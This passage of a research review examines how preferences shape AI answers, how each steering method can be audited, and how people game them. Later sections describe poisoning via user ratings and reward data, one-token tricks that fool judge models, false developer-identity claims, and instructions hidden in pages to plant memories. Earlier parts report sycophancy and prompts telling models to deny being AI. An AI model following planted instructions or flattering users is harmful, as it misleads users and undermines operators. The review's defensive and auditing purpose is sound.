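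OpenAI edited the system prompt as a stopgap until it restored the old weights, and has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised more personalisation. Given the later findings on profiles, the personalisation features need their own sycophancy tests.

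### Remedies at inference

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate. When the full past dialogue was in the model's context, this instruction improved its performance by 31.6% on questions where memory conflicted with evidence. But answers that should have used the user's preferences got worse in every set-up, by 13% to 21%. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 10% to 28%.

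Bensal and colleagues also tried a warning, along with two changes to what Mem0 stores, and checked how well the model could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on recall test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extract from the assistant's messages as well | 20.3% | 75.2% |
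| Store a summary of the conversation instead | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Keeping the correction beside the claim worked better than warning the model about the claim, and it did not reduce recall. Neither change to storage is ready for a product, because the version that included the assistant's messages often recorded the correction as something the user believed, and the summaries could not account for later changes of mind.

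Software can also leave the profile out when the answer should not depend on it. *PersistBench* (2026) describes these cases as questions that call for a neutral, factual answer, independent of the user's beliefs or attributes. Leaving memory out of every request goes too far, because some questions need it. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on MemSyco-Bench, which includes such questions. The model averaged 13.5% accuracy without memory and 44.0% with a gate that chose which memories to pass on.

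The gate is a separate language model that reads the question and the retrieved memories. It classifies each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and the question as objective or personal. A fixed table then determines whether to keep the memory, drop it, or add a label such as "This records a belief the user holds, not an established fact". The gate reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four small models that Sharma and colleagues tested, but it was not clearly better than simply labelling every memory. It also had little effect when a stored preference conflicted with evidence, as three of the four models still followed the preference at least 80% of the time.

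Activation steering added little to the gate. Sharma and colleagues built a sycophancy vector from 100 pairs of answers and subtracted it from Llama's internal activity during inference. Sycophancy fell from 35.8% to 31.3%, a change that was not statistically significant. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) describes a more selective method, which intervenes only when a probe of the model's internal activity estimates that personalisation is distorting the facts in an answer. The paper reports better factual accuracy with no loss on personalised questions, which a warning in the prompt failed to achieve.

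## How can each method be audited?

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's release tests because none of them measured sycophancy. Catching such a fault earlier, or working out afterwards which part of a product caused it, requires access to the relevant records and the ability to experiment on the system. The steering methods differ greatly in how much inspection and experimentation they allow, and to whom.

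### Four tests

An auditor may work for the developer or the operator, or may be a user, a regulator or an outside researcher. Four tests cover most of what an audit has to establish about a preference:

- Reading: can the auditor see everything that the system stores?
- Tracing: can the auditor see when the preference entered a particular answer?
- Rerunning: can the auditor repeat the request without the preference and compare the answers?
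- Removal: after someone deletes the preference, can the auditor confirm that it has gone?

Of the first three, only rerunning measures cause and effect. If $b$ is some behaviour, such as opening a letter with "Hi there", the effect of a stored preference $m$ on request $x$ is

$$\Delta=P(b\mid x,\text{with }m)-P(b\mid x,\text{without }m).$$

Models sample their answers at random, so one answer of each kind is weak evidence. If the behaviour occurs about half the time, 20 answers of each kind give $\Delta$ a standard error of 16 percentage points, and 200 of each reduce it to 5 points.

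### Preference data

Auditors of RLHF read the preference data because they cannot read a preference in a model's weights. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an embedding down into a few active features, to find what distinguishes the answers people choose from those they reject. Across seven datasets, a small number of interpretable features accounted for most of what a black-box model could predict about the choices. Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while HH-RLHF raters disliked them. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples made models trained on the data much safer without reducing their general performance.

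That method shows which way a dataset leans. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for individual bad labels among the 160,800 training pairs of HH-RLHF. For each pair $i$, their software finds the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. It asks a language model which of the two answers people preferred, and notes the probability of the recorded label $y_i$. Then it asks again with one neighbour $j$, including that neighbour's label, in the context as an example. The shift is

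$$\Delta LL_{i,j}=\log P(y_i\mid x_j,y_j,x_i)-\log P(y_i\mid x_i).$$

A strongly negative shift suggests that the two labels express opposite preferences. The software flags pairs whose average shift is unusually low compared with neighbouring pairs. It also flags pairs with an unusually high average shift, because the model initially gave the recorded label a very low probability. Scoring the whole dataset took less than ten processor-hours.

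Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each of about 8,500 flagged pairs with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases, which gave 3,873 flawed records. Raters had preferred an unhelpful evasion in some of these records and harmful instructions over a safe refusal in others.

The list is a good guide to where to look, but 3,873 is not a count of the errors in HH-RLHF. Gemini classified 32.4% of the flagged pairs as flawed, but also 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. If the 14.9% rate held throughout the dataset, about 24,000 pairs would be flawed. The verdicts also depend on which model is used. When Song and colleagues checked the dataset's test split with models from three companies, all three verdicts matched on only 48% of the pairs.

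Even an accurate record of a rater's choice may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Others hold a firm opinion, but about something other than what the researcher meant. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

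When Ghafouri and colleagues dropped the most inconsistent raters in tests on two datasets, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some verdicts will change whenever a panel shrinks, because narrow majorities are easy to overturn. But the 13-point shift in the average suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction, and the researchers describe the inconsistency as directionally biased, though the result doesn't prove that the remaining raters were right.

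To check for this, an auditor needs data that many preference datasets lack: the same item shown to the same person in different sessions, equivalent items worded differently, and answers shown in random order. Even these checks would not detect the disagreement between the two raters about what "helpful" means, because each rater is consistent.

### From the data to the weights

Even a complete and accurate record of what every rater chose and why would not show an auditor what the model learned from it. Song and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on HH-RLHF with DPO, then compared its preferences with the recorded labels, including some confirmed to be flawed. The model agreed with the recorded choice for 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of flawed ones, although it had trained on both. It disagreed with most of the flawed labels, apparently because it applied the pattern in the rest of the data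 to them. An auditor who saw that raters had preferred harmful instructions in some record, and concluded that the model would too, would probably have been wrong.

An auditor can also make the reverse mistake. Nobody at OpenAI intended to reward mentions of goblins, and a reader of the "Nerdy" instructions would have found only a request for playful language. A model also learns from several stages of training, so an auditor who reads the data for one stage doesn't see what the model was trained on in the others.

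The reward model offers a closer look, because an auditor can feed it any answer and see the score. One can add a paragraph of padding, or a compliment to the user, and check whether the score rises. With samples from the reference model, one can even forecast what training would do. If a share $p$ of the reference model's answers show behaviour $b$, then for the ideal RLHF solution the odds become

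$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid b\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{not }b\big]}.$$

If 5% of answers flattered the user and carried three times the average weight of the others, the share of flattering answers would rise to about 14%. This forecast is accurate only to the extent that real training approximates the ideal, and it covers only behaviours the auditor thought to look for. Developers also rarely share the reward model.

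Tracing fails for RLHF because the training affects every token and leaves no entry in a log. Rerunning is possible in two ways. A developer who kept the reference model can compare it with the trained one, which shows the effect of the whole training run but not of any one preference. To isolate part of the data, the developer has to train again without it. Song and colleagues retrained after flipping or deleting the confirmed label errors. Accuracy on the full test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, so removing thousands of bad labels made a small difference. They trained only one model from scratch for each version of the data, though the repaired set also did better in a check that used five random seeds for the last part of training.

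A check with Gemini confirmed human labeling errors in 191 of 450 suspicious test pairs. Three aligned models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of those pairs, compared with about 37% of the whole test set. An audit that counts agreement with these labels therefore lowers some models' scores for choosing the better answer.

To remove a behavior, a developer can restore an earlier set of weights and check that the file is identical to the old one. If the developer retrains the model instead, they have to test for the behavior again to find out whether it is gone.

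### Logs for scorers and steering vectors

Best-of-N is easier to audit than its unreadable reward model would suggest. The N candidates are all ordinary samples from the reference model, so a log that keeps them already contains the answers that users might have received without the scorer. For any measurable property $f$, such as length, the scorer's average effect over $R$ requests is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\Big[f(y_i^{\text{chosen}})-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(y_{ij})\Big].$$

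If the candidates average 210 words and the chosen answers 240, the scorer is selecting answers that are 30 words longer than average. The auditor can also apply a different length penalty to the stored candidates and see which would have been chosen, without generating new ones. The auditor can't tell from the log why the reward model scored one candidate above another.

When the scorer intervenes during generation, as in ARGS, a log can record each point where the reward led to a token other than the language model's most probable one. But every later token depends on that change, so the auditor has to generate the unsteered answer separately.

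The log for a steering vector must record which vector was used, the layer, the strength $\alpha$ and the random seed. An auditor can't tell what a vector does by reading its numbers, and a file name such as "brevity" shows only what its maker intended. However, comparing outputs with the vector on and off isolates its effect unusually well. With $\alpha=0$ the model is exactly the original one, so any difference beyond chance comes from the vector.

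An auditor with access to the next-token probabilities can trace the vector's influence more finely. One takes the steered answer and computes, at each position $t$,

$$D_t=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathbf v}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

High values mark where the vector changed the choice of token most. A brevity vector might show a peak wherever the answer could have ended. The comparison also has to cover more than the intended trait, since a vector usually changes other behaviours too.

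Switching off a scorer or vector removes its effect at once, except in conversations that already contain steered answers. These audits all depend on logs that the operator owns. A customer who sees only the final answer can't tell whether a scorer or a vector was used.

### The text of system prompts

A system prompt is written in plain language, so reading it takes no special skill. But most providers keep theirs confidential to protect their designs and make their products harder to attack.

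Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, audited the prompts of 88 commercial AI products. They worked passage by passage, labelling 3,249 instructions as protecting users or working against them. Their eight categories are disclosure that the product is an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, freedom from manipulation, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness.

Of the products, 98.9% had at least one protective instruction, but only 24% had one under every heading. About 40% had at least one instruction that worked against users. One told the model never to admit to being an AI language model. Another told it to use personal data but to "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation", which would prevent a user from tracing a stored preference.

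The number of protective instructions per product more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's products had the most, averaging 62.3, while some companies averaged fewer than five. These counts describe the text of the prompts, not how the products behave. A long prompt has room for more protective instructions, and a developer may leave out an instruction to refuse dangerous requests if the model has already been trained to refuse them.

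Lin and colleagues propose that developers submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. The auditors would keep the text secret, report problems to the developer and publish only whether the prompt passed. This would answer the main objection to disclosure. But a pass applies to only one version, and an operator can edit a prompt in minutes. The auditor would also need to confirm that the prompt in use is the one they approved, for instance by comparing a digital fingerprint of the approved text with the one in the operator's logs.

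Even a complete and current prompt does not reliably show what a model will do. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviews 287 papers and finds conflicting claims about what prompt instructions can achieve. Some studies report that stating a value in the prompt makes unsafe answers less frequent. Others find that models remain unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety instructions, or that they follow values built in by their developers, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values introduced in the prompt. A product may also combine instructions from the model's developer, the company that built the application and the user, none of whom can see everything the others wrote.

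A US executive order on "woke AI" in federal agencies and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat prompts as something to regulate. Neumann and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of control. Disclosure has a narrower use, because a prompt is good evidence of what its author wanted. Lin and colleagues describe how a Shanghai court sentenced two developers to prison after finding that they had written prompts to get round the ethical limits of their companion app.

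An operator can test the effect of a line in the prompt by deleting it and running the same requests again, as Anthropic did when it traced a drop in Claude Code's test scores to one sentence about length. Outsiders can run a similar test if the operator publishes the prompt and sells direct access to the model, but their setup will lack the product's tools, memory and any hidden text the software adds.

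### Grok in 2025

Two failures at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, show how publishing system prompts can and can't help with auditing. The first came in May 2025, when Grok's account on X began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement on X on 15 May, xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt early on 14 May, which had bypassed the company's review process and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and have staff monitor the bot around the clock.

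In July the same bot praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. In a statement on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to software upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours and had brought outdated instructions into use. xAI's engineers had run the bot with various lines of its instructions removed to find which ones were responsible. They singled out instructions not to worry about offending politically correct people, and to reflect the tone and language of the post the bot was answering. The latter could lead the bot to give extremist replies to extremist posts.

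In July, the software assembled the text for each reply from other users' posts as well as the instructions, so a published prompt file wouldn't have been enough to reproduce the failure. xAI's description of the update as independent of the underlying language model is fair, but how far a model will go in matching the tone of an extremist post depends on its training, so the prompt was probably not the whole cause.

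Auditing published prompts also relies on the company to publish all of them. According to press reports cited by Lin and colleagues, prompts for several Grok personas were exposed in August 2025, including one with an instruction to act as a "crazy conspiracist".

### What ChatGPT wrote down

A preference memory also consists largely of text. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) draws on chat histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their data under European privacy law. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users. Each entry was linked to the message that had triggered it, so the researchers could check who had initiated the entry.

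They searched those messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and found that ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share, over 95%, among users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with a search that also covered Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for typing errors. OpenAI's documentation states that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, and users may welcome this. But they can't work out what the assistant has stored by remembering what they asked it to keep.

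Estimates of how accurate the entries were vary by measure. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's history. This is the source of the most quoted figure, that 84% of entries were grounded in the user's context. The history included earlier memory entries, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one. Word overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. A judge model used to assess meaning classified 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One user who asked for bands like Nirvana got the entry "User likes Nirvana". Some of the "unsupported" entries may have come from uploaded files that weren't available to the judge model.

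The reading test exposed a gap between policy and practice. OpenAI's documentation stated that ChatGPT would not volunteer to remember sensitive information, yet 35% of the users with memories had at least one containing health information. Zaman and Hoque add that ChatGPT tended to record passing symptoms as lasting traits of the person.

Both studies examined ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. With the newer background summary, an auditor can no longer simply match each entry with the message that produced it. ChatGPT may instead show sources below an answer, such as a past chat or an email, but OpenAI cautions that this list may not include every factor that shaped the response.

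### What the memory page leaves out

To find out how much an assistant remembers beyond what it displays, an auditor needs to know what the user told it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from diet to medical history. They chose rare values so that a correct answer would probably come from memory rather than a guess. In June and July 2026 they gave these details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, during ordinary tasks. They then deleted the chats but kept the memory. To look for the details, they checked the memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered in general, and asked about each attribute in turn.

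| Assistant | On the memory page | Answer to a general question | Answers to specific questions | Answers that leaked a detail after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | none | 16.9% | 30.1% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | none | 18.1% | 34.9% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 2.1% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 15.4% |

The first three columns give the share of the 83 attributes that each method uncovered. On average, the memory page fell 21 percentage points short of the specific questions. The gap was about 25 points in a second round, where the details arrived in pasted text that contained words like "remember". The often-quoted "20% less" is a share of all 83 attributes, not of what the assistant had stored, so it understates the problem for some products. The three methods together showed that ChatGPT had stored 80.7% of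 the attributes, and its page listed about half of those. Claude's page did as well as the specific questions, but it was also incomplete, because the three methods together found more (31.3%).

Gemini's result predates the memory summary Google began offering that autumn. ChatGPT's gap is consistent with OpenAI's warning that its summary may leave things out.

Asking an assistant what information it has about a user does not replace a complete record, because a response of "I don't have that information" is weak evidence that the information is absent. When asked directly, Copilot responded that it did not have one persona's date of birth, but it gave the date when the request was worded differently.

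### Deletion

For the removal test, Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the memories, waited 48 hours and questioned the assistants again. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that still revealed a correct detail, averaged over both rounds and over direct and indirect questions. All five assistants revealed some correct details. ChatGPT's answers included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of an American work visa, which were very unlikely to be correct by chance. A correct answer about alcohol use or relationship status is weaker evidence because it is easier to guess.

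The study doesn't show that the companies keep such details permanently. According to OpenAI, deletions take time to spread through its systems, it may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days, and when a user switches off the use of past chats, it schedules the information derived from them for deletion within 30 days. A check after two days may therefore have found data that was still being deleted. The results also varied for no obvious reason: when asked directly, Copilot leaked details in 23.8% of answers after the first round and 1.9% after the second. Because the study used two invented people and only free accounts, the ranking of the five products is uncertain. The finding that deletion had not fully worked after two days is better supported, and a natural next step would be to check again after a month.

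Users can also fail to delete a fact because it is stored in several places. To remove one from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first came up, then look for it in the summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the fact less often but doesn't delete the source, which makes a stored preference harder for an auditor to detect.

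### What a memory fails to keep

An incomplete memory page omits some of what the system has stored. A system can also fail to store what it should, and good answers are weak evidence that it has stored everything it should. In *MEMAUDIT*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave each of 50 simulated users 31 hidden facts, such as a standing preference for blunt feedback. The users worked through ordinary tasks with an assistant that never saw the list but could pick up the facts along the way. A reader model then tried to reconstruct each fact from the assistant's memory alone, and a judge scored each attempt from 0 to 1.

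Five memory systems had an average recovery score of about 0.6, yet the assistants using them completed nearly every task, and so did an assistant with no memory. An operator who measured only task success would have concluded that all the systems worked equally well.

Ma and colleagues gave the reader model either the whole store or only the five entries that the system's own search returned. Scores were lower with the search, which means that some facts were in the store but hard to retrieve. They also checked the conversations behind each failure, because a memory system can't store a fact that the user never revealed. General preferences survived fairly well, but single events and what they had meant to the user were often lost. Recovery also suffered when a store was too big for the reader model's context, and a human auditor with thousands of notes to read would face the same difficulty.

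### With and without one memory

ChatGPT users can run a crude version of the rerunning test by asking the same question in a normal chat and in a temporary chat with the unpersonalised setting, which ignores existing memories and custom instructions. (OpenAI reserves the right to use limited context for safety in rare cases.) This tests the whole memory at once, whereas testing a single entry requires a way to withhold only that entry.

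*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed memory before storing it. For example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague, and the software proposes the memory "user is strictly vegetarian". ConMem generates three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where the person, time or scope has changed. For each request, a model writes one answer with the memory and one without. A judge that doesn't know which is which picks the better answer, and a second judge decides whether the memory caused the difference.

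A memory gains 1 point if it helps with the relevant request and half a point if it helps with the changed one. It loses 1 point if it does harm on either of the first two requests, 1.5 points if it does harm on the changed one, and half a point if it leads to needless personalisation where it wasn't relevant. Suppose the vegetarian memory spoils a dinner suggestion (−1), has no effect on a question about a spreadsheet (0) and steers the user away from a steakhouse for their own birthday (−1.5). The total is −2.5, so the system doesn't store the memory.

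Zhang and colleagues tested this on 1,079 possible memories that real users had accepted or rejected, with invented conversations to supply the context. ConMem matched the users' decisions 75.2% of the time, only slightly better than storing everything, which would have matched 72.2%. Its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected memories, was 64.2%, compared with 50% for storing everything. So the comparison helps predict users' decisions, but it misses many of the memories they rejected. One reason may be that it uses a single pair of answers per request, which can differ by chance.

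The same procedure would work for auditing entries already in a store, with more samples and with requests from the user's own history. It would require generating at least two answers for each entry and request, which is reasonable for one disputed memory but would take a lot of computation for a whole profile.

### Are external preferences easier to audit?

The evidence supports the common claim that prompts and memories are readable, unlike weights, but only for someone who controls the software. That person can print the exact text that reached the model, delete one line and run the request again within seconds. To remove a preference from the weights and test the result, a developer has to retrain the model.

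Most operators keep their system prompts private, so outsiders can't read them. Text that is available may be incomplete, as the memory pages were. Even complete text may not have the effect it describes. In BenchPreS, models applied preferences where they didn't belong, and in long conversations models stopped following instructions that were still in the context. Access, completeness and effect need separate checks because a provider can satisfy one without the others.

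Outsiders can sometimes audit RLHF more easily than stored preferences. Researchers at Google could search every pair in HH-RLHF for errors because Anthropic had published it, and anyone can run an open model alongside its reference version. No outsider can list everything that went into a ChatGPT memory summary. An outside audit can therefore depend more on how much a company discloses than on whether it stores a preference as text or weights.

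| Method | Reading | Tracing | Rerunning without it | Confirming removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Preference data, if published; not the weights | Not possible | Compare with the reference model, or retrain without part of the data | Restore and verify old weights; test a retrained model again |
| Scorer | The rule for using it; the reward model only by trying inputs | Scores and rejected candidates, if logged | Already in the log for best-of-N; new answers needed for token-level guidance | Switch it off and check the log |
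| Steering vector | Numbers without a plain meaning | Strength and layer, if logged; influence on each token with model access | Set the strength to zero | Immediate in a new conversation |
| System prompt | Plain text, if the operator discloses it | Present in every request, but the effect of one line is not visible | Easy for the operator; approximate for outsiders | Inspect the full text that reaches the model |
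| Preference memory | Plain text, but the user's view may omit much of it | A list of sources in some products, possibly incomplete | Users can switch off the whole memory; testing one entry takes control of the store | Delete every copy, then test again after the retention period |

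## How can users and outsiders game each method?

Anyone who can access the place where a preference is stored can try to insert their own. The damage depends largely on how many people share that place.

| Who acts | What they can reach | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who rates answers | Training data, if the provider trains on ratings | Everyone who uses the next version | Restore the old weights, or retrain without those ratings |
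| A contributor to a preference dataset | The reward model and, through it, the weights | Everyone who uses a model trained on the data | Remove the records and retrain |
| A supplier of steering examples | The vector | Everyone whose requests receive it | Recompute it from clean examples |
| The author of a text that a model scores | One score or decision | Others competing for the same result | Score again with a better scorer |
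| A user who misstates who they are | Their own conversation and profile | Mostly that user, unless the assistant controls shared tools or data | Correct the profile and check identity outside the model |
| A company or stranger whose page or email the assistant reads | The reader's memory | That reader | Delete the entry and everything derived from it |
| Another user of a shared memory | The common store | Everyone who shares it | The same, across the whole store |
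| The operator | System prompt, scorer, vector and memory | Every user of the product | Only the operator can |

The operator doesn't have to trick anything, and users can't edit a system prompt that works against them.

### Ratings that train a shared model

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could teach a model something false through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They assumed that the provider regularly trains on users' ratings. The attacker chooses the prompts and rates the answers but can't write them, so the attacker can teach only what the model can be prompted to write at least some of the time.

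Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open model, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were malicious. They used KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. In multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the model chose the attacker's description 65% of the time, up from 5% before the training. With false financial news, 100 malicious examples were enough for a statistically significant effect. Adding 10,000 benign examples did not remove the effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who watched only such tests would have missed the attack's effect. The researchers suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while benign ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't cancel them.

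Open-ended answers were much harder to shift. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. With 10,000 examples, half of them malicious, false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to induce. The original 200 malicious examples led the model to include a known security flaw in 60% of its programs, probably because it could already write the flawed version. With DPO, the false claim about the animal appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones. This effect is far smaller than with KTO, though the paper calls the two comparable.

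The experiments also assume that the provider does not filter out suspicious prompts or limit how much one account can contribute. Hillel and colleagues could not test a commercial provider's safeguards. It is also unknown whether 100 examples would matter among the several million that a popular assistant might collect.

Earlier work assumed an attacker with more access, who could also write the answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a particular company or group favourably or unfavourably. They added corrupted comparisons to two public datasets, equal to 1% to 5% of the original data. In 80% to 95% of cases, the resulting reward models preferred answers with such mentions to the answers people had originally chosen. Their accuracy on ordinary HH-RLHF comparisons was about 72%, the same as a clean reward model's, so a standard accuracy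 test would not have revealed the corruption. In most experiments, one round of training against the corrupted reward model doubled how often the language model made the wanted mentions.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found the corrupted records hard to detect because they closely resembled real ones. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data helped by preventing one corrupted dataset from affecting both.

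### Raters who exaggerate

A rater can also shift the outcome by exaggerating a real preference. Suppose one of ten raters picks the brief answer 60% of the time, and the other nine pick it 45% of the time. The long answer then wins 53.5% of comparisons. If the first rater always picks the brief answer, that answer wins 50.5%, and the reward model will score brief answers higher.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training procedure strategyproof if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. Ordinary RLHF fails this test when raters' choices are partly random, as in the example. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that RLHF passes in the limit where each rater always makes the same choice in the same comparison. Such raters can misreport which option they prefer,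 but not how strongly they prefer it, and RLHF then works like a separate vote on each issue. Real raters fall between these two cases, so providers should expect them to have some incentive to exaggerate.

Limits on each user's influence address both exaggeration and malicious ratings. If a provider counted at most ten ratings per account in each round of training, an attacker would need ten accounts to supply 100. Fake accounts are cheap, so the provider would also have to detect them. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) proves a stronger guarantee for its own method, which adjusts a model over several rounds using many users' preferences. The number of preferences an attacker must control in each round grows with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, the attacker needs ten times as many preferences, which is a tenth of the former share. The guarantee holds even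 if the attacker knows everything about the system, but it does not extend to KTO or DPO.

### Corrupted steering examples

A steering vector depends on its examples in a way that simple arithmetic can show. If a share $p$ of the examples on each side has the wrong label, the difference between the averages becomes

$$(1-p)\mathbf{v}+p(-\mathbf{v})=(1-2p)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

With 30% of the labels swapped, the vector keeps its direction but shrinks to 40% of its length, which the operator can correct by raising $\alpha$. Examples of another behaviour, with vector $\mathbf{u}$, do more harm. If they make up a fraction $p$ of the data, the vector becomes $(1-p)\mathbf{v}+p\mathbf{u}$, which also steers towards the other behaviour, and raising $\alpha$ strengthens that effect.

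*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) measured how corrupted data damages the length and direction of real steering vectors. Using an average that gives less weight to unusual examples restored much of the lost length, particularly at moderate levels of corruption, but did little to correct the direction.

### Answers written to please a scorer

A person whose text a reward model will score can deliberately exploit the same mistakes that over-optimisation exploits by accident. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists some of the surface features that can raise a score regardless of how helpful an answer is: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold type. The paper corrects for them during inference, without retraining the reward model.

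Scorers can fail even when they have a correct answer to compare with. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) submitted replies with no content, some just a punctuation mark, to several judge models on five sets of reasoning problems. The judges marked these replies as correct up to 80% of the time. Retrained judges resisted such replies and still performed well on ordinary ones. Caution about unfamiliar answers can also help. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model preferred a long answer with detailed steps to a short, correct one. The long answer ignored the required format, so the caution score marked it as unusual.

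Neither remedy would stop a well-written but false text, such as a job application with an invented qualification. The scorer would need to check the text against an outside source.

### False claims about oneself

Users may also claim a role to try to get different treatment. Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that they were one of the model's developers. All five rejected the unsupported claim. Qwen, Mistral and Llama accepted it later in the conversation, after the user did well on a technical test that the model itself had written and graded. Claude refused to set a test, and ChatGPT set one but concluded that the answers couldn't establish identity.

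In the cases Abbas and Xu tested, the user gained no new permissions by being believed. The evidence for Qwen and Mistral is weak, though, because those models only denied any change when asked. Llama did refuse actual requests for confidential details. The greater risk is in products that act on the model's judgment or save it. A preference memory that recorded "the user is a developer" would carry the mistake into later conversations without the doubtful test behind it. Abbas and Xu conclude that a login or another check outside the model has to establish identity.

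*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) measured how much such checks help in hiring. A user without authority asked an AI evaluator to shortlist candidates from 56 CVs, half of which had required qualifications removed. When the prompt didn't show where the request came from, the evaluator complied 65% of the time. Rules about which users could give instructions reduced this to 6%, and marking the request as user input reduced it further. Banning all changes to the instructions also reduced it to 6%, but would have blocked authorised users too.

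A user who misstates a taste or a belief mostly affects their own answers, unless several users share a memory. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) proposes such a shared memory and notes that it would need defences against people who deliberately contribute misleading lessons. Its design records who contributed what, which would make deletion possible, but the study did not test this. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that false content can spread between assistants through a shared store, and that searching a common pool can return another user's entries.

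### Planted memories: attempts and effects

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to store instructions favouring themselves in AI assistants' memories. Its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. The prompts were typically hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page, and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and some used freely available tools made for the purpose.

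These were attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many users clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many recommendations changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted text in documents that a user might give an assistant, and followed it through storage, retrieval and use. An automated search had refined the text to make storage more likely. When the models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored planted preferences and beliefs in 64% of cases and GPT-5.5 in almost 100%. If the user later raised a related subject, the software retrieved the entry at least 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 8% for unrelated subjects. With all three stages combined, the assistant responded as the attacker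 intended in 41% to 74% of related conversations, depending on the model.

A plainer text from earlier work was far less effective on some models. GPT-5.5 stored it 4% of the time and Claude never did, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro stored it 62% to 79% of the time. The operator's choices also had an effect, since GPT-5.5 stored less when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it the way Anthropic or Google does.

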